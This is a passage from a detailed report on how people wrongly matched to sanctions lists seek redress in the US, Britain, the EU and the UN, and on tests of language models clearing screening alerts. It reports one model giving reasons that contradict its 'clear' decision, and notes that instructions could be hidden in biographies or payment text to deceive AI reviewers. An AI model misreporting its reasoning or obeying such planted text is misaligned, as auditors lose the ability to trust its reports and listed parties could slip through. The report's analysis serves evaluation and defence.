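- 1,322 reports that someone has unblocked or transferred blocked property.

The 1,322 reports should include the mistakes that banks correct under FAQ 1196. They also include transfers that courts ordered, and they leave out most releases under a licence. Even if all of them concerned corrected mistakes, the corrections would equal only about 2 per cent of the number of blocks that banks report. The 9,700 applications include both cases of mistaken identity and cases that did involve a sanctioned party, such as a family's payment that passed through a sanctioned bank. Neither figure shows how many innocent people have had money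 frozen, and both leave out customers who give up.

Interest on a blocked account partly compensates for the delay, but the good-faith protection described earlier will usually defeat a customer's claim for a lost sale or missed rent payment. OFAC's procedures do not help someone whom a firm has only delayed or turned away, because there is no blocked property to release. Sergio Ramirez got his alert removed by writing to TransUnion, but a shopper refused by a retailer's screening software may not know whom to contact.

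### The same mistake in Britain and the EU

A British customer also starts by complaining to the bank, but can then take the complaint to an outside body. When a bank refuses a payment, the payment rules generally require it to notify the customer and give the reason if possible, unless another law forbids this. The bank normally has 15 working days to answer a complaint about a payment service and eight weeks to answer most others.

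A consumer or small business that is still unhappy can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free and independent of both the bank and the Treasury. It decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances, and its decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it. It can award money for financial loss and distress, but it cannot authorise a payment that sanctions forbid. A case can take months. The section 44 defence described earlier protects banks in civil proceedings, but it is less clear how much weight the ombudsman should give it. The service is mainly for a bank's own customers, so a foreign supplier waiting for the money may have to rely on the British buyer to complain.

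Under the Council's best-practice guidance, national sanctions authorities in the EU should look into claims of mistaken identity and, if a claim proves correct, inform the person and the firms concerned. These authorities also enforce sanctions, so they are not neutral in the way a court is, but they did not make the bank's match and have no reason to defend it. European customers can therefore still take their evidence to a public body without the bank's cooperation, roughly as Americans could before 2024. Response times probably vary a good deal among the 27 member countries. A customer who also wants compensation has to show that the bank was negligent.

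### Asking OFAC to remove a name

A listed person can petition OFAC for administrative reconsideration. The petition can argue that OFAC lacked a sufficient basis for the listing or that circumstances have changed. It can also propose remedies, such as replacing a company director, reorganising the company, or selling a blocked vessel and leaving the proceeds in a blocked account.

A petitioner first needs to know the case against him. The 1997 regulations let listed people ask for the factual basis of the decision and review the material behind it, except for classified or privileged documents. The 2024 version of the procedure contains no such provision. In practice, OFAC supplies some of this information in a "courtesy document", which it describes on its petition form as a list of sources identifying unclassified information that supports the listing. A list of newspaper articles may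 show a petitioner what he is accused of, but it will not include classified evidence such as an intercepted phone call, even if that evidence was decisive.

On 29 June 2026, OFAC launched an online Reconsideration Portal for petitions and courtesy documents (OFAC 2026). The form asks for information that OFAC previously gathered through rounds of questionnaires, which should remove some of the delay. Morgan Lewis' *OFAC Launches Online Reconsideration Portal for Seeking Removal from Sanctions Lists* (2026) cautions that the review itself may take as long as before, because OFAC may have to consult other agencies or evaluate classified material. OFAC's *Best Practices for Delisting Petitions* also tells petitioners to expect delays because of the volume of petitions.

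OFAC expects about 300 petitions a year, roughly a sixth of the number of names it added to the SDN List in 2025. It estimates that a petition takes three hours to prepare and that an officer needs about an hour to review it and open a case. Three hours looks low for anyone disputing the facts, who may need bank records, company documents and witnesses from several countries.

OFAC, the office that listed the petitioner, also decides each petition. It may refuse a meeting, but it must issue a written decision. A petitioner who is denied can apply again, but OFAC may refer to its earlier decision unless the petitioner presents new arguments or evidence.

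There is no official success rate for petitions. One of the two people who commented on the portal plan asked for statistics on outcomes and workload, but OFAC did not mention these among the suggestions it had adopted. Counting removals would not show a living petitioner's chances, because some removals come from OFAC's own reviews. Those of July 2026 did, and they included seven defunct or outdated Colombian drug listings as well as the dead people and old Iraqi entities mentioned earlier, according to Al-Monitor.

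Outside scrutiny has been limited as well. Sanction Law (2024), a lawyer's blog, complained that the Treasury's inspector general had been announcing a review of OFAC's listing and delisting procedures for three fiscal years. *TFI's Ukraine-/Russia-related Sanctions Program Complied With Requirements* (2024), the inspector general's review of one programme, however, found that the programme followed the rules but that the records of listing decisions were not always complete or closed on time. Those records matter to an appeal because a later reviewer has to judge the decision from them.

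Influence may also help a listed person get delisted. Justyna Gudzowska, who worked on delistings at OFAC under President Obama, told Export Compliance Daily (*OFAC Sanctions Delistings Increasingly Lacking Transparency, Former Official Says*, 2025) that agencies used to discuss these decisions with each other and that the decisions rarely reached senior leaders. Prominent targets could always hire lobbyists, she said, but officials still took time to examine the evidence. She thinks recent delistings have been more openly political. This is one former official's judgement, and it is hard to test without published reasons or statistics.

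Large companies can sometimes negotiate their removal from the list. TURBOFAC's *OFAC RPPR 31 CFR 501.807* lists several such agreements, including one with EN+ and the aluminium producer Rusal. OFAC removed those companies in January 2019 after the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska agreed to cut his stake in EN+ to below half, though he stayed on the list himself. The agreement served the purpose of the sanctions by separating the companies from Deripaska, but a small trader has nothing comparable to offer.

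### Challenging OFAC in court

A listed person can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute for challenging federal agencies. The judge reviews whether OFAC acted lawfully and had reasonable support in its records, but does not decide afresh whether the person belongs on the list. National Law Review calls this standard highly deferential and cites *Fares v. Smith* (2018). In that case, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against people whom OFAC had listed as drug-money launderers. The court rejected their argument that OFAC had told them too little, finding that its unclassified summaries gave them enough information to respond.

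The emergency-powers statute allows the government to show classified evidence to the judge alone, which puts the listed person at a serious disadvantage. The judge can check whether the evidence supports the listing, but the listed person and their lawyers cannot point out that an informant had a grudge or that the man in a photograph is actually the person's cousin. Foreigners with few ties to the United States may also be unable to rely on the constitutional right to due process.

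*Goetz v. Gacki* shows how a delisting dispute can reach court. OFAC listed Alain Goetz in March 2022 because it believed his Ugandan company had refined gold from parts of the Congo controlled by armed groups. He had nominally stepped down from the company by then. He filed two delisting petitions, and his case was before a federal court in Washington in 2025.

Challenges to OFAC's legal powers may be more likely to succeed than disputes over facts. In November 2024 another federal appeals court held that OFAC could not sanction certain programs used by Tornado Cash, a service that obscures the source of cryptocurrency. The judges did not need secret evidence to decide that the programs were not property, because nobody owned or could alter them. OFAC removed Tornado Cash from the list in March 2025.

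Even a fully successful appeal only removes the person from the list. According to Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026), the Administrative Procedure Act does not allow damages against a federal agency, and OFAC has no deadline for deciding petitions. A businessman who wins after three years gets his frozen assets back but no compensation for the contracts he lost.

### The Kadi judgments and the UN Ombudsperson

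The main improvement for people on UN lists followed a long dispute over Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman. A Security Council committee put him on its Al-Qaida list in October 2001, and the EU then froze his assets. Neither told him what the evidence was. He could not sue the Security Council in any court, so he challenged the EU regulation that carried out its decision.

The EU's lower court ruled in 2005 that it could hardly review a measure the Security Council had required. The European Court of Justice disagreed in September 2008. It accepted that it could not review the Security Council's decision, but held that a European regulation had to respect fundamental rights even when it carried out such a decision. It found that the EU had violated Kadi's rights to defend himself, to effective judicial review and to property. The court annulled the regulation as it applied to him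 but left it in force for three months so that the EU could correct the violations.

The EU obtained a short summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi and listed him again. He sued again and won in 2010. The EU appealed and lost in July 2013, in a judgment that still governs European sanctions cases. Under it, judges must check that at least one of the stated reasons is supported by evidence and is enough by itself to justify the listing. If the authorities will not produce the evidence, judges must decide on the material they have. In Kadi's case, the summary contained allegations that were too vague or unsupported.

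These cases created a problem for the Security Council because a European government could not obey both the UN and its own courts. In December 2009, the year after the first judgment, the Council created an Ombudsperson for the Al-Qaida list, which now also covers Islamic State.

A listed person can apply directly to the Ombudsperson without a government's support. The Ombudsperson spends about four months gathering information from states and about two months in discussion with the petitioner, though both periods can be extended, and then reports to the committee on whether there is currently a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless all 15 committee members agree to keep the name on the list or one of them refers the case to the Security Council. Before then, a single member could keep a name on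 the list by objecting.

By the early 2020s, about 90 petitions had gone through the full process, and roughly 70 per cent had succeeded. The committee had never overturned a recommendation. Kadi left the UN list through this process in October 2012, 11 years after he was put on it, though OFAC kept him on its own list until 2014. People with the strongest cases are the most likely to apply, and some of them had cut ties with their old associates, so the success rate does not mean that most people on the list are there wrongly.

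The Ombudsperson process has three weaknesses. A state may refuse to show the Ombudsperson secret intelligence, and a petitioner does not see the intelligence that states do share. The office is not backed by a court, and it was vacant for almost a year from August 2017. It also covers only about a third of the names on the UN's Consolidated List. Everyone else has to use the Focal Point for De-listing, an office in the UN Secretariat. The Security Council strengthened the Focal Point's procedures in 2024, but the committee that listed the person must still agree to the removal.

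### Annulments in the EU

The Kadi judgments also help people whom the EU lists on its own initiative. The Council of the European Union must give reasons for a listing, and the listed person has about two months to ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, to annul it. The judges examine whether the listing has a solid enough factual basis, so their review is more demanding than the American one.

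Roughly 100 sanctions cases reached the General Court in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The court does not seem to publish a success rate for them. Its cases of all kinds have recently taken about a year and a half on average, and either side can then appeal.

A person who wins in court may still remain on the list. In April 2024 the EU's General Court annulled the original listings of two Russian bankers, Mikhail Fridman and Petr Aven, because the Council had not adequately supported its reasons. The judgment covered only February 2022 to March 2023. The Council had since renewed the listings, so both men stayed on the list and had to challenge the later decisions separately. The EU renews its Russian asset freezes every six months and can change its reasons and evidence each time. Regular renewal requires the Council to reconsider each name, but a court may then be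 ruling on a decision that the Council has already replaced.

EU rules allow a court to consider security-sensitive evidence that the listed person cannot see, but governments have rarely if ever used this procedure. They tend to rely on press articles and other open sources, which is fairer to the listed person, who can see and respond to them. However, the Council may lose some cases in which governments hold better evidence that they are unwilling to produce.

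European courts can also award damages. In 2014 the General Court awarded €50,000 to Safa Nicu Sepahan, an Iranian engineering company, for harm to its reputation after the Council listed it without any evidence. The company had asked for far more to cover lost business, but did not convince the judges that the listing had caused those losses. The Court of Justice upheld the award in 2017, six years after the listing.

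### Ministerial review and the Shvidler case in Britain

A person on the UK Sanctions List can ask the minister to remove the listing and, if that fails, ask the High Court to review the decision. The government must provide a statement of reasons but may leave out sensitive material. If the case depends on secret evidence, the court can hear that evidence in a closed session, where a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate represents the listed person's interests. The advocate can challenge the evidence but generally cannot discuss it with the listed person after seeing it. When an American judge reads secret evidence alone, no one challenges it on the listed person's behalf.

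The leading case concerns Eugene Shvidler, a British citizen born in the Soviet Union. Britain froze his assets in March 2022 because he was associated with the Russian businessman Roman Abramovich and had been a director of Evraz, a mining and steel company with operations in Russia. Nobody accused him of breaking the law. He argued that freezing everything he owned was disproportionate to any pressure it could put on the Russian government.

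In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court rejected Eugene Shvidler's appeal against his sanctions listing by four votes to one. The majority held that judges must decide for themselves whether a listing is proportionate, but should allow ministers wide latitude on foreign policy and on what sanctions are likely to achieve. A listing could be justified as part of a larger effort even if the government could not show that that listing alone would change Russian policy. Lord Leggatt, dissenting, thought the government had not given good enough reasons for such a severe restriction on a citizen's liberty.

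Few listed people seem likely to win under the majority's approach. If each listing needs only to contribute something to the combined pressure, evidence that it has achieved nothing will not help much. Apparently no one had persuaded a British court to quash a listing under the 2018 sanctions act by the time of the judgment, although ministers had removed some people after reconsidering. A person who wins can get damages only if the minister acted in bad faith. Shvidler waited more than three years for a final answer, with his assets frozen throughout.

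### Removal from the Entity List

A foreign company on the Entity List can appeal in writing to the End-User Review Committee, which also decides who goes on the list. The committee includes officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and sometimes the Treasury. It can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so a single department can keep a company listed even if all the others vote to remove it.

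A listing notice normally gives a brief reason, such as supplying a military programme, but rarely includes evidence. Under the regulations, the committee is supposed to vote within 30 days after its members receive a complete request, but questions and consultation can make the process much longer. BIS does not appear to publish how many requests it receives or grants. A company can improve its chances by changing its conduct or accepting inspections.

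Courts offer less protection against export-control listings than against OFAC's, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act. In 2020 BIS listed a subsidiary of Esquel, a Hong Kong textile group, over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang. The subsidiary argued that BIS had no power to list companies over human rights. Because ordinary review was unavailable, it had to show that BIS had clearly exceeded its powers. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington found that it was unlikely to succeed and refused to suspend the listing.

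A chip designer that cannot buy American software may go out of business before the committee decides, even if its money is not frozen.

### Which complaint gets a better hearing

The table compares the routes. "Independent" here means that the person deciding neither made the original decision nor works for the body that did.

| Route | Notice | Reasons | Independent decider | Speed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
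| *"I am not the person on the list"* | | | | | |
| United States | From the bank, if it chooses | No duty to explain the match | Not of the bank; OFAC if the customer seeks a licence | A day if the bank agrees; otherwise no deadline | Money back with interest |
| Britain | Usually from the bank | Usually, if the law allows | Financial Ombudsman Service | Weeks to months | Money back, possibly compensation |
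| EU | Usually from the bank | Usually, if the law allows | National authority, then courts | Varies by country | Money back; damages for negligence |
| *"I should not be on the list"* | | | | | |
| OFAC petition | Public listing | Unclassified sources on request | No | No deadline | Removal |
| American courts | Public listing | Unclassified record | Yes, but deferential | Often years | Removal, no damages |
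| UN Ombudsperson | Public listing | Summary | Yes, but the committee can overrule | Most of a year or longer | Removal |
| EU General Court | Public listing | Yes, with evidence if challenged | Yes | About 18 months, plus any appeal | Annulment, occasionally damages |
| British courts | Public listing | Yes, with secret parts withheld | Yes, but deferential | Often years | Removal; damages only for bad faith |
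| Entity List request | Public listing | Brief | No | 30-day target for the vote | Removal |

A listed person has more formal rights than an unlisted customer who is blocked by mistake. He can read the listing, usually gets some reasons, and can in most cases reach a judge, but his chances of winning are poor except before the Ombudsperson and, to some extent, in the EU. The unlisted customer has a much stronger case, and a helpful bank can release his money without lawyers or officials. If the bank is unhelpful, however, an American customer has to prove that he is not the listed person, and he may not know who that person is.

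The reasons for a slow and secretive process are much weaker when a customer has been mistaken for a listed person. A court reviewing a listing may have to weigh intelligence and foreign policy, but an official deciding whether a customer is the listed Khalid Rashid needs only the customer's documents and the public list entry. OFAC could reopen the compliance release to any party and promise an answer within 30 days. A forged passport might occasionally deceive OFAC, so blocked money should not be released automatically if it misses the deadline. Instead, OFAC could be required to tell the customer which detail still matches and what document would settle the question.

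## What happens when AI models clear the alerts

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can compare a customer's record with a sanctions-list entry and judge whether they describe the same person. In three public tests, they wrongly matched far fewer innocent parties than older methods did. In two of those tests, most of the models also missed more true matches than a simple rule did.

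### Company names and street addresses

Allen and Hatfield gave eight language models the 2,756 comparisons of organisation names and street addresses described earlier. They used a large and a small model from each of Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Amazon. In each prompt, they explained the task, gave a few examples and asked for a score from 0 to 100. They then counted matches at thresholds between 80 and 95.

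The best of the older methods was a "weighted ratio", which chooses among several fuzzy algorithms based on the lengths of the two names. The large models produced 92 per cent fewer false positives than this method and found 11 per cent more true matches on average. The small models produced 80 per cent fewer false positives than the weighted ratio and found about as many true matches as the large models.

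The improvement in detection depended on how well the researchers had cleaned the text. On raw text, the models found 40 per cent more true matches than the average fuzzy method. After the researchers expanded common abbreviations such as "ltd" and "rd", the lead fell to about 17 per cent. A bank with poor text cleaning could therefore get much of this benefit from a list of abbreviations. The reduction in false positives hardly changed, because expanding abbreviations does not help software tell NPC International from NVC International.

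The models gave most lookalikes a score below 10 and most true variants a score above 90, so moving the threshold made little difference. This spares a bank the awkward choice described earlier, but it also makes wrong scores hard to spot, because a bank that planned to send only middling scores to a person would find few of them.

The large models took about three minutes on average to make 400 comparisons, and the fuzzy algorithms took seven milliseconds. A large model making one comparison at a time would need about 570 years for the 40 billion comparisons in the earlier example of a bank's daily screening, but only 75 minutes for that bank's 10,000 alerts. For payments, a language model is therefore practical only after a faster method has discarded most of the list.

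The ten countries in the test also left out Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi, which Allen and Hatfield note are the most common original languages on OFAC's lists.

### Pairs of watchlist records

Smith and colleagues assembled 755,540 pairs of records from the OpenSanctions database, each labeled to show whether the two records match. They tested models on samples of up to 10,000 pairs and compared them with RegressionV1, the rule-based system that wrongly matched the two men named Khalid Mehmood.

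Their main measure, F1, combines precision (the share of accepted matches that are right) and recall (the share of true matches that the method finds).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The result is high only if both parts are high. The table shows four of the methods, with the models using a standard prompt and no examples.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | True matches missed per 1,000 |
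|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegressionV1 (rules) | 84.5% | 99.4% | 91.3% | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 99.1% | 99.0% | 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 96.2% | 99.3% | 97.8% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.1% | 92.1% | 95.5% | 80 |

The rules and the models make opposite errors. RegressionV1 accepts too many pairs, partly because OpenSanctions set its threshold low so that analysts would see every plausible match. The models more often reject pairs that belong together, typically when one name is in Latin letters and the other in Cyrillic or Arabic, or when a typing error has put the two birth dates a day apart. The prompt's instruction to look for conflicts may have encouraged this.

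F1 gives the two errors equal weight, which sanctions law does not. Claude Opus 4.5 has a better F1 than the rules but misses about 13 times as many true matches. It is also about a year and a half newer than GPT-4o, so a bank cannot assume that a later model will be safer at this task. (Stronger models have since appeared, and their results could differ in either direction.)

The F1 scores also look better than they would at a bank, because 77 per cent of the pairs were true matches. A program that answered "same" every time would have an F1 of 87 per cent. GPT-4o wrongly accepted about 4 per cent of the pairs that did not match. At that rate, it would fail to clear about 390 of the imaginary bank's 10,000 false alerts, and only about one in 42 of the remaining alerts would be a true match, though that would still be a great improvement on one in 1,050.

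A third of the labelled pairs did not come from a separate human judgement. For example, when an analyst merges two records of a politician, the database automatically merges the records that link the politician to the same office. All these pairs count as true matches, and some may be easy to identify. If GPT-4o made all its misses on the pairs that analysts had judged, it missed about 1.6 per cent of the true matches among them, compared with 0.9 per cent overall. Most of the records are also public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

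### The level-1 reviewer's job

Huyut came closest to testing what a bank's level-1 reviewer does. He gave each model the 291-word policy described in the section on human reviewers and asked whether to clear or escalate, while the earlier studies asked whether two records matched.

The test used 7,103 entries from the British and EU sanctions lists and 12,200 invented customers. Of these, 1,200 represented listed people, some with Turkish spellings, missing middle names or typing errors. Half also had a small error in the date of birth that reviewers had to tolerate under the policy. The other 11,000 were innocent, including namesakes with different birth dates and people with the same birth date as a listed person and a similar-looking surname.

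Fuzzy matching raised the alerts. Three open-weight models, which a bank can run on its own computers, then reviewed them. So did a simple rule that cleared an alert only if the dates conflicted. The table leaves out 21 listed customers with faulty data and counts misses only among listed customers who had an alert to review.

| Reviewer | Innocent customers sent to level 2, per 1,000 screened | Listed people wrongly cleared |
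|---|---|---|
| Escalate everything | 135.5 | 0% |
| Date rule | 24.4 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16.9 | 1.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 7.0 | 2.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.6 | 1.6% |

The models saved work by comparing names. If Mr Rashad shares a birth date with the listed Mr Rashid, the date rule has to escalate him, but a model can recognise that the surnames differ. Gemma sent 7 innocent customers to level 2, while the rule sent 298.

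Before running the main test, Huyut registered a safety standard. A model would pass if its miss rate was no more than 2 percentage points above the rule's, after allowing for chance. All three models passed, but only because of a mistake in the data.

The program that created the customers was supposed to make a trivial change to some birth dates, such as one wrong digit in the day. If this produced a day of 0 or above 28, the program substituted the 18th. A birth date of 30 May could become 18 May, which the policy treats as a real conflict. This affected 21 listed customers. The date rule followed the policy and cleared them when they came up for review, but the scoring counted each clearance as a miss. The models escalated nearly all of them, against the policy, and the scoring counted that as a success.

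The mistake made the rule's miss rate appear to be 1.8 per cent, about the same as the models'. Huyut noticed that the rule should have missed nobody and traced every miss to the faulty dates. Without the affected customers, the rule's miss rate was zero. Allowing for chance, the models' rates could have been 2.5 to 3.2 points higher, so none of them met the standard.

The corrected comparison makes the date rule look somewhat better than it would be in practice, because no listed customer was meant to have a conflicting birth date. Real lists and bank records contain wrong birth dates, so a date rule would clear some listed people.

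The three models also made different kinds of mistake. DeepSeek treated tolerable date differences as conflicts in 18 of its 21 misses. Gemma mostly treated spelling or word-order variants as different names. Qwen recorded assessments that called for escalation but then cleared the customer in 17 of its 24 misses. For example, it might describe a name as a variant and the dates as compatible, but still give "clear" as its decision. An auditor who read only the explanation would find nothing wrong. This weakens the case for relying on a model's written reasons as a safeguard, though a bank could catch this particular error with a few lines of code that compare the assessments with the decision.

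None of the three studies gave the same alerts to human reviewers, so their results don't show whether replacing level-1 reviewers with a model would let more or fewer listed people through. A 2 per cent miss rate might be much better than what banks achieve now, given that TD Bank's reviewers dismissed four correct alerts out of five on one customer. A model that receives each alert separately is also unaffected by earlier false alarms, which can make human reviewers careless.

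### Why people should check cleared alerts

Level 2 receives only the alerts that a model escalates, as it does when humans do the first review. Huyut therefore argues that banks should draw their samples for human review from the cleared alerts.

But a small random sample of the cleared alerts would find few mistakes. Suppose a model at the imaginary bank clears 9,900 of the 10,000 false alerts and 2 per cent of the 9.5 correct ones. About one in every 52,000 of its clearances is wrong. If the bank handles a million payments a day and rechecks 5 per cent of the cleared alerts, it will find a wrongly cleared listed person about once every 105 days. At six minutes per alert, each find takes about 5,200 hours of work.

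Sampling by type of decision should work better. Gemma's errors suggest checking the alerts that a model clears because of the name alone, especially if one spelling could be a transliteration of the other. The bank can also plant test alerts, which is much cheaper with a model than with human reviewers. It could test 5,000 planted alerts overnight, and a model with a 2 per cent miss rate would wrongly clear about 100 of them, enough to show which kinds of names the model tends to miss. The bank would need to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the prompt.

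Finding a pattern matters because a model may repeat a mistake. Huyut ran the models on settings meant to give the same answer to the same input. At TD Bank, a different decision on the fifth alert stopped the customer, but a model on those settings would probably have cleared all five.

### Dividing the work between rules and models

The results point to a layered design, in which each method does the part it is good at.

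1. A fast fuzzy filter compares every name with the list and raises alerts.
2. A rule compares the dates of birth, tolerating the small differences that the policy allows, and clears the alert if the dates clearly conflict.
3. A language model judges whether the remaining names are variants or different names.
4. A person investigates every alert that the model does not confidently clear, and checks a sample of those it does.

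A rule should compare the dates, not a model, because the comparison is simple arithmetic. The models in Huyut's study described the relation between the dates correctly in just over 98 per cent of alerts, while a correctly written rule makes no such errors. The rule has to include a tolerance, though, because another rule in the study that required an exact date match missed about half of the listed people.

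The design also needs to handle failures safely. Huyut counted any reply that software could not read as an escalation. If unreadable replies cleared the alert instead, a technical fault could let listed people through without anyone noticing. Huyut dropped a fourth model after a pilot because only 59 per cent of its replies were readable.

Huyut did not test this combination of a date rule and a model that judges only names. Allen and Hatfield tested a version of the fuzzy filter combined with a language model. Their system accepted exact matches and anything with a fuzzy score above 98, rejected anything below 45, and sent the rest to the model. This cut the average time for 400 comparisons from 180 seconds to 99 with the large models, or 49 with the fastest of them, and accuracy stayed almost the same. But Allen and Hatfield chose the two limits using results from the same test data, so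 a bank would have to set and check its own.

Their system would not be enough for personal names. The two Khalid Mehmoods have identical names, so it would match them without running the model.

If the filter doesn't flag a listed person, no later layer can catch them. In Huyut's test, the fuzzy filter found every exact name but only 69 per cent of the Turkish spellings of Arabic names, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. Overall, the filter missed 83 of the 1,200 listed customers, while no model wrongly cleared more than 25 of those the filter flagged. A bank with many Turkish customers would therefore gain more from improving its filter than from choosing a better model.

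One possible improvement is to use embeddings, which turn names into lists of numbers so that software can find related names even if their letters differ. Adding embeddings raised detection of the Turkish spellings to 74 per cent, and of Turkish versions of Cyrillic names from 90.5 to 96 per cent. In total, embeddings found 22 more listed customers but also produced 1,560 more alerts. A person could hardly review 70 extra alerts for each extra match, but a model might make this practical.

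OpenSanctions has been trying a different kind of layering to merge records in its own database. After a conventional matcher proposes a pair, one model decides whether to merge it and a second checks for reasons to distrust that decision. If they disagree, a person decides. In one case, the first model chose to merge two records, each of a Chinese politician, with matching names, birth months and ethnicity. The second flagged the match because one record described a delegate for Ningxia and the other a delegate for Gansu, and each delegate represents a single province.

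A second model helps only if it does not make the same mistakes as the first. OpenSanctions reports that models have often failed to recognise that a defence minister can later become prime minister. If both models made that mistake, they would agree, and no person would see the pair of records.

Giving a model more text to read also creates a way to deceive it. OpenSanctions expects that someone will eventually hide instructions to AI models in an official biography. The free-text line in a payment would be even easier to use, since the payer writes it. A bank could reduce the risk by giving the model only the names and the list entry, but the model would then lack context that might clear an innocent customer.

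### What banks use and what supervisors expect

There is little public information on banks' use of AI reviewers. OpenSanctions, which sells data to compliance teams, says that some customers already use language models to assess alerts, but that most teams are still deciding whether to use them. Silent Eight, which sells AI for resolving name-screening alerts, has announced HSBC and Standard Chartered as customers. Its work with them began before the current language models, so these contracts are weak evidence of how the newer technology performs.

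The clearest published example of a language model doing this job is ARIA, an AI agent that asks human experts for help when it is unsure. Its developers say TikTok Pay uses it to check customers' names. Huyut calls it the closest earlier work because its developers reported both false alerts and missed matches, but they used private data and no fixed written policy, so outsiders cannot repeat their test. The same problem affects the reductions in false alerts that software companies advertise, which mean little unless the companies also disclose how many listed people their products missed and who chose the test cases.

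In a joint statement in December 2018, American bank regulators encouraged banks to experiment with new anti-money-laundering technology and said that an unsuccessful pilot should not by itself lead to criticism. The statement did not relax OFAC's strict liability, so a bank whose model clears a listed person is as liable as one whose employee does.

In June 2026, Europe's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority opened a consultation on draft guidelines for monitoring customers (AMLA, 2026). The guidelines concern money laundering more than list screening, but many banks run both through the same department. CMS's *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR* explains that firms should consider whether AI would help them detect risks, and that owning the technology does not prove that a firm's monitoring works. A&O Shearman's *AMLA consults on draft guidelines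 on ongoing monitoring of business relationships* reports that the draft also calls for effective human oversight "where appropriate". The authority planned to finish the guidelines by the end of 2026.

The Dutch campaign group Privacy First (2026) reads the draft as requiring firms to use automated tools unless they cannot. It objects that small firms would have to justify doing without systems that even banks struggle to run properly. It also criticises the section on suspending customers for leaving out the customer's side. It wants firms to explain why they need information, allow enough time for an answer, telephone if the answer is unsatisfactory, and offer a remedy to customers who do not understand what is happening. Those steps would help a customer whom a model had confused with a listed person, however accurate the model was overall.

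### European limits on automated decisions

The European Union will apply a new anti-money-laundering regulation from 10 July 2027. It makes checking customers against sanctions lists part of customer due diligence, and Article 76(5) allows firms to make decisions with AI on three conditions:

- the system may use only data that the firm obtained through due diligence;
- a decision to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, or to change the level of due diligence needs "meaningful human intervention";
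- the customer can obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except where it concerns a report of suspected money laundering.

The second condition covers acceptances as well as refusals. If a model clears an alert on a new customer and the bank opens the account, a person may have to play a real part in that decision. Checking a sample of cleared alerts a month later might not be enough. Huyut points out that this is difficult for banks, because a model that saves work by sending fewer alerts to people also removes people from the decisions it makes.

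The wording fits payments less well. An "occasional transaction" is one made outside a lasting customer relationship, so holding an existing customer's transfer may not require human intervention under this article. Only the customer has a right to an explanation, not the person at the other end of the payment. If a model in Lyon wrongly matches a Turkish supplier to a sanctioned company, the supplier must rely on its French buyer to ask why.

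The regulation also lets banks in an official information-sharing partnership exchange AI-generated information only if the process had adequate human oversight. Without such a rule, one model's false match could cause trouble for a customer at several banks.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Nonnemann, in *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing*, describes the new anti-money-laundering regulation as a supplement to the GDPR.

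Companies might try to avoid the rule by having one calculate a score and another make the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA would not disclose how it weighted the factors in her score, and argued that its business customers made the actual decisions.

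The judges held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could not get an explanation from either company. The agency would not owe her one because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen. TransUnion and its car dealers divided responsibility in much the same way when they stopped Sergio Ramirez.

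An ordinary sanctions alert probably does not meet the SCHUFA test, because reviewers clear nearly all alerts and so do not draw strongly on the score. That changes if an AI reviewer escalates only a few customers and staff refuse almost all of them without investigating. The model's output would then largely determine the result, even though a person formally approved it. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* notes that the GDPR requires people to take a real part in the decision. For a bank, that should mean a reviewer who has the list entry, the time to read it and the authority to overrule the model. Even then, automation bias could lead the reviewer to defer to the model.

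Article 22 protects people but not companies, and it is unclear whether a three-day payment delay counts as a significant effect. It also does nothing to catch false negatives, since a listed person whom a model wrongly clears has no reason to complain. Article 76(5) is broader in this respect because it also requires human intervention when a firm accepts a customer.

Regulators have begun to enforce limits on automated decisions in other fields. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information* (2025) discusses a €492,000 fine on a financial company that did not adequately explain automated rejections of credit-card applications. In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €825 million for deactivating drivers' accounts without real human intervention, according to Meelo (2026), a company that sells identity-checking software.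 Neither case involved sanctions, but a wrongly closed bank account could raise the same issues.

The limits are looser outside the EU. Britain relaxed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits most automated decisions if people can contest them and have a human review them. The United States has no general federal equivalent.

### Whether the EU's AI Act covers screening

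The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including requirements for accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Annex III lists the high-risk uses and does not include sanctions screening by banks. The nearest entry covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud. Another covers systems used by law-enforcement authorities or on their behalf. Neither entry would normally cover a bank that checks its own customers to comply with sanctions law.

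Some cases are doubtful. A credit agency that fed a sanctions match into a person's credit score would come much closer to falling under the creditworthiness entry, and the law-enforcement entry might apply if a government asked a bank to run searches for a criminal investigation. A plain date rule or edit-distance formula probably falls outside the Act, because the definition of an AI system excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

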